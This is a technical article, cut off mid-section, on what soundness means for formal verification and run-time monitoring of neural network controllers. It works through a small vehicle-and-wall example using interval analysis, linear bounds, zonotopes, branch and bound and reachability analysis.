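# Soundness of formal verification and run-time monitoring for neural network controllers

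## What do verification and run-time monitoring each promise about a neural network controller?

A controller is a program that reads the state of a physical system and chooses the system's next action. In a car's cruise control, the state includes the speed and the gap to the car ahead, and the action is an acceleration. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, but many now train neural networks instead. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough on examples or in a simulator. Trained controllers often work well, but nobody has written down the rule that such a network follows. Engineers therefore can't confirm that it will never drive into a wall by reading the program, and tests cover only the states they choose to try.

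Formal verification and run-time monitoring both go further than testing. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically, before deployment, that the system stays safe from every starting state in some set. In run-time monitoring, a second program reads the system's states during operation and checks whether that one execution meets the same safety requirement. Researchers use the word "sound" for both, but a sound verifier and a sound monitor give different assurances, and the word's meaning varies between papers on monitoring.

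### Controller, plant, closed loop and run

The physical system under control is the *plant*, and the word also covers the mathematical model of it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state and u the action, and the controller as u = π(x). Substituting the controller into the plant gives the *closed loop*, x(t+1) = g(x(t)) with g(x) = f(x, π(x)). The loop is what makes the problem harder than checking a network on its own. Each action changes the state that the controller sees next, so a small error at one step becomes part of the input to the following one.

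A *run* is one execution, the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), … Disturbances such as wind can make several runs possible from the same initial state. *Closing the Loop* (2026) therefore includes a set of admissible perturbations in its definition of a closed loop, along with the initial states, the time step and the horizon (the number of steps considered).

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. *Closing the Loop* expresses it as an "avoid" property, which requires every run to stay out of a set of unsafe states at every step. A "reach" property requires every run to arrive at a goal. An avoid property is enough to express collision avoidance, but requirements about deadlines and durations need a richer language, such as signal temporal logic (STL).

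### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle is p metres from a wall. Once a second a very small network reads p and sets the speed v, in metres per second, for the coming second:

v = N(p) = 0.5·ReLU(p) − 0.25·ReLU(p − 2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The vehicle holds its speed for the whole second, so the next distance is p − v, and the closed loop is g(p) = p − N(p). The vehicle is safe if p never falls below 0. The starting distance is between 1 and 3 metres.

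If p = 3, the two ReLUs receive 3 and 1 and pass both through, so v = 0.5·3 − 0.25·1 = 1.25, and the next distance is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75. At 1.75, the second ReLU receives −0.25 and outputs 0. The speed is then 0.875, the next distance is also 0.875, and the vehicle keeps halving its distance every second after that.

With one input and two ReLUs, the controller is simple enough to check by hand. Up to 2 metres the second term is zero and g(p) = p/2. Beyond 2 metres g(p) = 0.75p − 0.5, which is more than 1. A positive distance therefore always leads to another positive distance, and the vehicle never touches the wall. If a method fails to prove this, it is because the method is imprecise, not because the controller is unsafe.

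Real controllers are too large to check by hand like this. Each ReLU can split the inputs into two cases, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider. Tsao (2024) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare verification tools on benchmarks that include a larger problem similar to the wall example. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another that suddenly brakes. The task is to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds, for whole ranges of initial positions and speeds.

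### The verifier's guarantee

Verification aims at a statement about all runs of a model:

for every x(0) in the starting set, every run from x(0) and every step t up to the horizon, x(t) is not unsafe.

For the vehicle, the property is that p(t) ≥ 0 for every p(0) in [1, 3] and every t. There are infinitely many starting distances, so no program can try them one at a time. The verifiers that matter here instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every value that can occur and possibly some that cannot. If this set does not overlap with the unsafe states, the property holds. If it does, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may contain only values that cannot occur. The software of Li and colleagues therefore returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

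Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual definitions, which amount to two implications in opposite directions:

- *Sound*: if the verifier returns "proved", the property holds.
- *Complete*: if the property holds, the verifier returns "proved".

A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe controller, but it may fail to prove that a safe one is safe. That failure is a false alarm, at least for anyone who treats "unknown" as a reason not to deploy. For the vehicle, a verifier that tracks every quantity as a plain interval cannot prove even the first step.

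In the competition results of Sasaki and colleagues, the tool JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor controller, although simulations indicated that the controller was correct. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a smaller set of starting states. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved the full benchmark after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach was sound but incomplete, so its "unknown" did not show whether the quadrotor was safe.

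A verifier can also be complete but not sound. For example, a program can search for a bad input and return "proved" if it finds none. Szász and colleagues note that this method is complete, because it cannot find a counterexample that doesn't exist, but not sound.

"Falsified" also needs care. An ordinary simulation computes only an approximate run, so one that ends in the wall is not conclusive evidence against the controller. The developers of CORA, another tool in the competition, therefore recheck any violating run with set-based analysis because, they write, "simulations are not sound".

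### The monitor's guarantee

A monitor has a smaller task. It reads the states x(0), …, x(k) of the run in progress and returns a verdict on that run. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, call a monitor sound if both of its definite verdicts are true:

- If the verdict is "violation", the run violates the property.
- If the verdict is "safe", the run satisfies the property.

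A monitor gives its verdict while the run is still going on, so the verdict has to cover the future as well. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), a monitor may answer "yes" only if every infinite extension of the observed run satisfies the formula, and "no" only if none does.

Once the vehicle has passed p = 0, no later event can undo the violation of the safety property, so the monitor can report it with certainty. But a run that has been safe for an hour can still violate the property in the next second, so a sound monitor generally cannot return "safe" for the whole run from observation alone.

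Aceto and colleagues show, for properties of finite and infinite runs, that a monitor can be both sound and complete only if the property is trivial. A complete monitor must give the right verdict on the empty run, before anything has happened. Verdicts are final, so that verdict also applies to every continuation, and by soundness it is correct for all of them. The property therefore holds for all runs or for none. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, for monitors as for verifiers. A monitor that never returns a verdict is sound, but it is useless.

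One way for a monitor to return a useful "safe" is to limit what the verdict covers. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) limits it to the run so far plus a short horizon h, such as the time the vehicle needs to stop. To look ahead, the monitor needs an over-approximation of where the plant can go within that time. At p = 1.75, for example, a monitor given the commanded speed of 0.875 can return "safe for the next second". This verdict depends on the model as well as on observation, because it holds only if the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

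People accept a guarantee about one run, rather than a proof that covers all runs, largely because monitoring takes less computation. Henzinger and colleagues compare checking a condition on a grid over the state space with checking it along a single run. If one dimension takes 100 grid points, six dimensions take about 100⁶, or a trillion, while the run still takes about 100. Grid checking is a naive method and good verifiers do much better, but the comparison explains why monitoring is appealing for systems with many state variables.

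The monitor also has to receive its evidence. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study monitors that combine messages from several machines, where an adversary can delay or suppress messages but not forge them. Suppose three events together amount to a violation and the monitor has received messages about two. It has the same information whether the adversary blocked the third message or the third event never happened, so if it must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of those cases. A monitor therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown", to stay sound and always answer on time. In fault experiments on a robot swarm, the protocol of Kekatos and colleagues never gave an unqualified "no violation" during an actual violation, while a coordinator that used whatever messages arrived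 did so three times.

### What authors mean by a "sound" monitor

Bertrand Meyer shows in Communications of the ACM that the same mistake can make a tool either incomplete or unsound, depending on the tool's purpose. Suppose a tool wrongly classifies reachable code as dead. If the tool is a style checker, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it is part of a compiler that deletes dead code, it is unsound.

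The best definition of soundness seems to be the one Smaragdakis gives in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, where an analysis is sound if its claims are true. Judging soundness therefore requires knowing what the analysis claims. A bug detector claims that its warnings are real, while a verifier claims that no bugs remain. Smaragdakis adds that tools that run the program are usually bug detectors, which would suggest that a monitor is sound if it raises no false alarms.

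Monitors for physical systems don't follow that rule. The literature contains at least these uses:

- **A true "safe" verdict.** Henzinger and colleagues define soundness by the positive verdict only. A warning from their monitor may be false.
- **No missed violation.** *Model-bounded monitoring of hybrid systems* (2021) describes a monitor that fills the gaps between measurements with a model over-approximating the system. Its alerts can be false, the absence of an alert proves safety, and the scheme counts as sound. *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs* (2022) uses the word in the same way, with the restriction that the guarantee covers discrete time steps.
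- **A true alarm.** *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016) explains the aim of its soundness theorem as making sure that every alarm corresponds to a real inconsistency, although the theorem itself covers the case without an alarm too.
- **Both verdicts true.** This is the definition of Aceto and colleagues, and Kekatos and colleagues also require it. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026) has separate names for the two halves: "positive soundness" for true violations and "negative soundness" for true all-clears.

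If a monitor has only two outputs and silence counts as "safe", guaranteeing that every "safe" verdict is true is the same as guaranteeing that no violation is missed. The two guarantees differ if the monitor can also return "unknown", because a monitor that returns "unknown" during a collision has missed a violation without giving a false "safe" verdict.

Some monitors give none of these guarantees in absolute form. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study random systems, where a single bad step may happen by chance. Their monitor accumulates statistical evidence that a safety certificate no longer holds, and the probability that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses. They do not guarantee that the certificate holds when the monitor raises no alarm, but they measure in experiments how quickly it detects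 real violations.

With this much variation, "the monitor is sound" tells readers little unless the author specifies which verdict the claim covers. A monitor that raises only true alarms may give no warning before a vehicle hits a wall, while one that catches every danger may stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

### Sound reasoning, the right program, the right physical system

Even if a verifier returns "proved" for the vehicle, whether the vehicle will stay clear of the wall still depends on the answers to three separate questions.

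**Is the reasoning sound?** This question concerns the verifier's mathematics and software, so it covers both the definitions above and bugs. For example, Szász and colleagues mention that some exact methods rely on complicated solvers whose heuristics can break soundness.

A proof about the formula for N(p) may not hold for the program that runs in the vehicle. The formula describes a function on real numbers, but the vehicle's computer evaluates it with rounding, in an order that depends on hardware and software, and so computes a slightly different function. Szász and colleagues distinguish *theoretical* soundness, a correct bound on the real-valued network, from *practical* soundness, a correct bound on the network as deployed. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

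A verification result may not hold for the real physical system, because it depends on a model of the plant. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) notes that any such model "necessarily deviates from the real world". Even seemingly minor modelling choices can reverse the result. On a pendulum benchmark in the 2026 competition, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach verified the controller, while a third tool, immrax, falsified it. The benchmark has the network update its action at fixed intervals, but immrax had assumed continuous updates and so analysed a different closed loop from the other two tools.

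This last question also applies to monitoring. If the vehicle starts 1 metre from the wall and its sensor reads 10 centimetres too far, the network receives 1.1 and sets the speed to 0.55, which leaves a true distance of 0.45 metres after one second. The following distances are 0.175, 0.0375 and −0.031 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall during the fourth second. The proof about g is correct, but g describes a vehicle with an accurate sensor. A monitor that reads the same faulty sensor receives a distance of about 0.07 metres then, and reports no violation.

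## How does abstract interpretation prove a property for a whole set of inputs?

Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values instead of single values. For the vehicle, a verifier starts with the set of all distances from 1 to 3 metres and carries out each step of the network and the plant on that set. The result is a set that contains every distance the vehicle can have one second later. If that set contains no negative number, the vehicle cannot hit the wall in that second. Approximation errors can accumulate over many control steps.

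Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) traces its use on neural networks to the AI2 system, which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018. The kinds of set that worked for ordinary programs suited networks badly. Networks have many nonlinear operations and typically no loops, so researchers designed new kinds of set for them, as the monograph *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) explains.

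### From one operation to a whole network

A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of real numbers, so a verifier works with an *abstract domain*, a family of sets that have short descriptions. In the interval domain, a description is a pair of numbers such as (1, 3). *Abstraction* takes a set and returns a description that covers it, so the set {1, 2.2, 3} becomes (1, 3). *Concretisation*, written γ, turns a description back into a set, so γ(1, 3) is the set of all real numbers from 1 to 3. Abstracting and then concretising the original set adds values such as 2.5 but removes none.

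Each operation f in the network, such as a multiplication or a ReLU, needs a counterpart f# that works on descriptions. The literature calls f# an *abstract transformer*, a term unrelated to the transformer architecture of language models. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, state the condition for soundness. For every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

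Applying f to any value that a allows must give a result in the set that f#(a) describes. For ReLU on an interval, f#(l, u) = (ReLU(l), ReLU(u)). This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest. Computing only the two ends is unsound for the absolute value. On [−1, 2], the ends give 1 and 2, but the input 0 gives 0, which lies outside [1, 2]. A verifier using that rule could report a false property as proved.

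The soundness condition covers a single operation, but a network chains thousands of them. Suppose the network applies f and then h, and their abstract transformers f# and h# are both sound. Then f maps any value in γ(a) to a value in γ(f#(a)). Since f#(a) is also a description, the soundness of h# applies to it, and h maps that value to one in γ(h#(f#(a))). Repeating this argument for each further operation covers the whole network. Mirman and colleagues use this composition to conclude that interval analysis over-approximates every ReLU network. A designer can therefore prove each abstract transformer sound once and reuse it in any network.

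As with whole verifiers, soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a transformer could always return "any real number". The hard part is keeping the sets small, and Gu and colleagues point out that there is in general no single best transformer.

### The vehicle with intervals

The closed loop for the vehicle is p − v, with v = 0.5·ReLU(p) − 0.25·ReLU(p − 2). Interval analysis goes through it one operation at a time:

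| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| p | [1, 3] |
| ReLU(p) | [1, 3] |
| p − 2 | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(p − 2) | [0, 1] |
| v | [0.5 − 0.25, 1.5 − 0] = [0.25, 1.5] |
| p − v | [1 − 1.5, 3 − 0.25] = [−0.5, 2.75] |

The last interval contains negative distances, so the proof fails. The vehicle is still safe, and its true distance after one second ranges over [0.5, 1.75].

The value −0.5 comes from combining p = 1 with v = 1.5. This pair never occurs, because at 1 metre the network sets a speed of 0.5. But the interval for v contains only a lower and an upper bound, not which speed goes with which distance, so the subtraction has to allow every pairing to stay sound.

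A tighter interval for v would not prove the vehicle safe, because even the exact range of the network's speeds, [0.5, 1.25], would put the next distance in [−0.25, 2.5]. The vehicle is safe because it drives slowly when it is close to the wall, and separate intervals for p and v cannot express that. Plain intervals are therefore a poor choice for closed loops in particular, even when they describe the network's output well.

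In this case, simplifying the expression before the analysis solves the problem. Since p is positive, ReLU(p) = p, and p − v simplifies to 0.5·p + 0.25·ReLU(p − 2). Interval analysis of the simplified expression gives [0.5, 1.5] + [0, 0.25] = [0.5, 1.75], which is the exact range. *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that, for ordinary programs, one transformer for a whole sequence of operations can be more precise than a chain of transformers for the individual operations. But nobody can do this algebra by hand for a network with hundreds of ReLUs.

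### Splitting the starting set

Another remedy is to keep the intervals but make them smaller. For example, the verifier can cut [1, 3] at 2 and analyse each half separately.

- For p in [1, 2], p − 2 is never positive, so ReLU(p − 2) is 0. The speed lies in [0.5, 1] and the next distance in [0, 1.5].
- For p in [2, 3], ReLU(p − 2) lies in [0, 1]. The speed lies in [0.75, 1.5] and the next distance in [0.5, 2.25].

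Neither result contains a negative number, and every starting distance belongs to one of the halves, so the vehicle is safe. Splitting helps because a shorter interval allows fewer impossible pairings of distance and speed. It also makes the ReLUs linear on each half. For instance, ReLU(p − 2) is a single straight line there because p − 2 keeps the same sign.

The proof only just succeeds, since the lower end of the first result is exactly 0. If the vehicle had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the wall, the verifier would need another cut. Cutting [1, 2] at 1.5 would be enough, because it raises the lower bound on the distance to 0.25.

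*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the general strategy behind such cuts. When an analysis reports a violation, the verifier checks whether the real system could produce it. If not, as with the −0.5 above, the verifier refines its approximation and tries again.

### Keeping the link between speed and distance

Linear bounds fix the problem at its source. Instead of two numbers, the verifier keeps two linear expressions for each quantity, one below it and one above it, written in terms of earlier quantities. Additions and multiplications by a weight are already linear and cause no loss. Only a ReLU whose input can have either sign needs an approximation. Li and colleagues give the rule for an input z between l < 0 and u > 0:

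α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line. The lower bound is a line through the origin that stays under the graph for any permitted α.

For the vehicle, z = p − 2 lies between −1 and 1. With α = 0 the rule gives 0 ≤ ReLU(p − 2) ≤ (p − 1)/2, and substituting this into p − v = 0.5·p + 0.25·ReLU(p − 2) gives

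0.5·p ≤ p − v ≤ 0.625·p − 0.125.

The verifier inserts the range of p only at this point. The lower expression is smallest at p = 1, where it equals 0.5, and the upper expression is largest at p = 3, where it equals 1.75. This gives the exact range, [0.5, 1.75], in one pass without splitting. The cancellation of p, which required algebra earlier, now happens automatically because the bound on v is still an expression in p when the verifier subtracts.

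DeepPoly and CROWN are the best-known algorithms of this kind. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, note that the two are mathematically identical. They work backwards from the output by *back-substitution*:

1. Write the output as a linear expression in the neurons of the layer before it.
2. To get a lower bound, replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its own lower expression, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper expression.
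3. Repeat, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left.
4. Insert the lowest or highest value of each input, again according to the sign of its coefficient.

The algorithm computes an upper bound the same way, with the roles reversed. The ReLU rule needs l and u for every neuron, so the algorithm first runs the same procedure for the neurons in earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, a backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

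The best value of α for bounding the controller alone can differ from the best value for bounding the closed loop. With α = 0, the bounds on the vehicle's speed are [0.5, 1.5], wider than the true [0.5, 1.25], but the bounds on the next distance are exact. With α = 1, the speed bounds are exact, but the lower bound on the next distance drops to 0.25. DeepPoly typically picks 0 or 1 for each neuron based on l and u, while later tools tune α by gradient descent.

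For the cancellation to work, the verifier has to analyse the controller and plant together. Li and colleagues therefore treat the whole closed loop as one *computation graph*, a network of elementary operations that can include the plant's equations as well as the neural network. Many plants have equations that multiply state variables or take sines of angles, and these operations also need linear bounds. For example, if x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, which gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

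Zonotopes also keep the link between quantities, by expressing each one as a constant plus multiples of shared noise variables that can each take any value from −1 to 1. The starting distance becomes p = 2 + ε₁. ReLU(p − 2) lies in the strip between ε₁/2 and ε₁/2 + 1/2, which a second noise variable can describe as 0.25 + 0.5·ε₁ + 0.25·ε₂. The next distance is 1.0625 + 0.625·ε₁ + 0.0625·ε₂, which ranges over [0.375, 1.75]. This range is enough for a proof, but its lower end is less precise than with linear bounds, because the strip has parallel edges and its lower edge goes below zero.

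| Method | Next distance for p in [1, 3] | Safety proved |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.5, 2.75] | no |
| Intervals, split at p = 2 | [0, 2.25] | yes |
| Zonotope | [0.375, 1.75] | yes |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0.5, 1.75] | yes |
| Exact range | [0.5, 1.75] | |

More precision usually takes more time and memory. An interval needs two numbers per neuron, whereas a linear expression may need a coefficient for each of many other neurons. The best compromise depends on the network, and until recently trying out alternatives was laborious. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, built a compiler, Neuton, that turns a short mathematical description of an analyser into a program for graphics processors (GPUs). They used it to run eight analysers, four of which nobody had run before, on 32 networks. One of their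 new designs, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them.

### Branch and bound

When linear bounds alone are too loose, a verifier can combine them with splitting. This is *branch and bound*, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, is built around it. The tool rewrites the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, that is, a range for each state variable. It then works in stages:

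1. Search for a counterexample by gradient descent, starting from many points. If the search finds one, return "falsified".
2. Compute a linear lower bound on F over the whole box. If its minimum is positive, return "verified".
3. Otherwise cut the box in two and bound F on each part. Discard the parts where the bound is positive and cut the others again.
4. Return "verified" when no parts are left, or "unknown" when the time runs out.

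The tool also has to choose which variable to cut. The simplest option is to cut the longest side, but Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply the length of each side by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. If the bound is 10·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ and both sides have length 1, this rule cuts x₁, because halving the range of x₂ would have little effect.

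In exact arithmetic, if F is continuous and stays above zero on the whole box, a finite number of cuts is enough, because the bounds converge to F as the parts shrink. The vehicle has one state variable and needed only one cut, but halving every side of a box with 12 variables produces 2¹² = 4,096 parts, and halving them all again produces almost 17 million. A GPU can bound tens of thousands of parts at the same time, which makes the method practical for many controllers, but the number of parts still grows just as fast. Properties that hold by a small margin require the most computation, because the parts must be small enough to make the approximation error smaller than the margin.

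### Limits on speed and precision

Singh and colleagues write in their monograph that verifying neural networks is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every property of every network. Verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is decidable, and Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness mentioned earlier for this case in 2017.

Finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm, because once we know which ReLUs have positive inputs, we can replace each ReLU with a linear function and check the linear constraints quickly. But finding the right combination of ReLUs can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. A formula might consist of clauses such as "a or b or c", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). A network can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three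 is true and 0 if all are false. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The network can also subtract a penalty a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1. The sum of the clause values minus the penalties can then reach the number of clauses if and only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below that number would therefore solve satisfiability, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

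This result is about the worst case, and a trained controller may be much easier to verify than a network that encodes a puzzle. Other results concern precision and apply to particular abstract domains, no matter how carefully the network is designed.

Mirman and colleagues prove that, for as few as three labelled points on a line, every ReLU network that classifies them has a true robustness property that interval analysis cannot prove. Robustness here means that the label stays the same when the input changes a little. They prove a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. If the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, and the network should keep each label within a distance r of its point, intervals cannot prove this for ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points when r = 0.5. Networks with one hidden layer that have the required robustness do exist, so the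 failure is entirely due to the analysis.

Baader and colleagues recount a more positive earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error above zero, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval analysis is precise to within that error. This is consistent with the three-point theorem, which requires proofs for regions that reach arbitrarily close to the place where the label changes, so any fixed error is too large.

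Whether intervals succeed also depends on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues show that for any piecewise linear function of one variable that never decreases (or never increases), some ReLU network lets intervals find the exact range. The vehicle's controller is an example. The expression

0.25·ReLU(p) + 0.25·(2 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(p)))

gives the same speed as N(p) for every p. On [1, 3], intervals now give [0.5, 1.25], the exact range of speeds, instead of [0.25, 1.5]. Two controllers that behave identically can therefore differ in how easy they are to verify. This is one reason why some developers train networks with the verifier in the loop.

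Linear bounds are more precise for functions of one variable, but their precision is also limited. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the tightest convex approximation of a single neuron is the smallest convex set that contains its graph. For ReLU(z) with z in [−1, 1], this set is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No convex method that approximates one neuron at a time, including intervals and DeepPoly, can be tighter than this triangle.

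Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) allows an exact analysis on every box with the triangle relaxation, which approximates each ReLU separately. For example, a network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the triangle's upper edge gives y + (x − y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Most controllers read several state variables, so this limit matters more for them than the encouraging results for one variable. A verifier can overcome the limit by approximating several neurons jointly or by splitting the problem into cases, but both take extra computation.

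### Checking the transformers

Every proof in this section relies on the soundness of each abstract transformer. Designers have traditionally proved this by hand, and they need new proofs whenever they change a transformer to make it faster or add an activation function. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automates the check. The user writes the transformer in a small specification language, in which all of DeepPoly takes 20 lines. ProveSound represents a neuron and its inputs by symbols and assumes that the bounds on the inputs are correct. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, to look for a case where the new bounds are wrong. If the solver finds no such case, the transformer is sound for networks with any number of layers,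 up to a chosen layer width.

ProveSound checked DeepPoly's ReLU transformer in about 1.5 seconds and its weighted-sum transformer, which includes back-substitution, in about 15 minutes for layers of up to 2,048 neurons. It also detected random bugs that Singh and colleagues planted in the transformers, usually within seconds but in the slowest cases after about half an hour. ProveSound checks the mathematical specification, so it does not rule out rounding errors or programming mistakes in the verifier's code. It also has trouble with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, for which the problem given to the solver may be undecidable.

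A language model can write the transformers if an automatic checker is available to reject wrong ones. Gu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The language model proposes several candidates, a second model repairs syntax errors, and ProveSound accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the next prompt includes the counterexamples and a score for how badly the bounds were violated.

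One test function was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. For inputs from −4 to 4, Llama generated the line (x + 4)/8 as both the lower and the upper bound. ProveSound rejected it because at x = 3 the line gives 0.875 and the function gives 1, so the upper bound is wrong. Llama and Claude produced a sound transformer only after many rounds of feedback, whereas GPT-5 needed no counterexamples. Gu and colleagues write that no sound DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid existed before, but the ProveSound paper had already reported checking one in 2.2 seconds. The experiment is still good evidence that the procedure works, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure discovers something new.

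For operations that already had hand-written transformers, GPT-5's versions were equally precise. For example, on a nine-layer ReLU network for recognising handwritten digits, both versions proved robustness for 85.6% of the correctly classified test images. Precision varied widely for other functions. On small networks of the same size, GPT-5's transformers proved robustness for 94% of the images when the activation function was GELU and 14% when it was ELU.

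The GELU transformer also contains a mistake. ProveSound cannot handle GELU, so this is one of the few transformers that Gu and colleagues verified by hand instead of with the solver, and they missed the error. They wrongly treat GELU as monotonic and take the interval bounds from the two ends of the input range. GELU(−3) is about −0.004 and GELU(−1) is about −0.16, so the function falls before it rises. On [−3, 1] the rule gives a lower bound of −0.004, which excludes the value at −1, the same error as with the absolute value earlier. The linear bounds in the same transformer are sound, so a robustness result that depends only on those can still be correct.

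### Faster analysers

Speed matters in branch and bound because the verifier analyses the same network again for every part of the starting set. Much of that work is identical each time. For instance, the network's architecture alone often determines which neurons appear in which linear expression. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) present Scepter in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. Scepter does this repeated work once, in advance, and generates a program that computes only the numbers. They prove that the program returns the same bounds as the original analyser in exact arithmetic.

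On GPUs, Scepter was on average between 11.9 and 44.4 times as fast as Neuton, depending on the analyser, and used 2.6 times less memory. It completed DeepPoly analysis on image classifiers with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation finished had about 968,000. Controllers are usually far smaller, so the results on splitting are more relevant to them. With the same splitting procedure and 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA, the bounding library inside α,β-CROWN, ran out of time.

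For DeepPoly, Scepter was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. In the worst case, where every split of the input region leaves both halves unproved, each round of splitting doubles the number of parts, so this speed-up allows about two and a half more rounds in the same time. Those rounds can complete a proof that was already close, but for a controller with a dozen state variables, halving every side of the region once takes twelve rounds.

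## How is the proof carried over many control steps?

Proving that the vehicle stays clear of the wall for one second leaves the next second open, and the one after that. *Reachability analysis* extends the proof by repeating it, with the result of each step as the starting set of the next:

1. Begin with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose for the states in the current set.
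3. Push the set through the plant model with those actions. The result contains every possible next state.
4. If the new set overlaps the unsafe states, stop and return "unknown", or split the starting set and try again.
5. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new set, until the horizon is reached.

The analysis of the loop is sound because the analysis of each step is sound and its result is a valid starting set for the next step. A chain of abstract transformers is sound for the same reason.

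### How the error grows

After one second the vehicle's exact set of distances is [0.5, 1.75]. Suppose a verifier starts from this set and analyses the next second with plain intervals. The second ReLU receives only negative numbers, so the speed lies in [0.25, 0.875], and the next distance lies in [0.5 − 0.875, 1.75 − 0.25] = [−0.375, 1.5]. This computed set is one and a half times as wide as the starting set, although the true set, [0.25, 0.875], is only half as wide as the starting set.

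The analysis of the third second then starts from a set that wrongly includes negative distances. It has to combine these with speeds of up to 0.75, and the result is [−1.125, 1.5]. After that, the lower end falls by another 0.75 every second. The real vehicle slows down as it approaches the wall and never touches it.

Splitting the starting set is a remedy, but it takes a lot of computation. A piece that lies below 2 metres, with centre c and width w, has centre c/2ᵏ and width 1.5ᵏ·w after k steps. Its lower end stays at or above zero only if w is at most 2c/3ᵏ, so every further step triples the number of pieces. Ten steps from starting distances between 1 and 2 metres require about 20,000 pieces.

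Linear bounds on the whole closed loop avoid the problem for the vehicle because they give the exact set at every step. With several state variables, a verifier can still lose precision if it stores only an axis-aligned box between steps. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is an axis-aligned square. The smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*.

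### Keeping the dependence from step to step

A verifier can avoid most of this growth by describing each set in terms of the starting state. A *Taylor model* does this with a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, the *remainder*, that bounds the polynomial's error.

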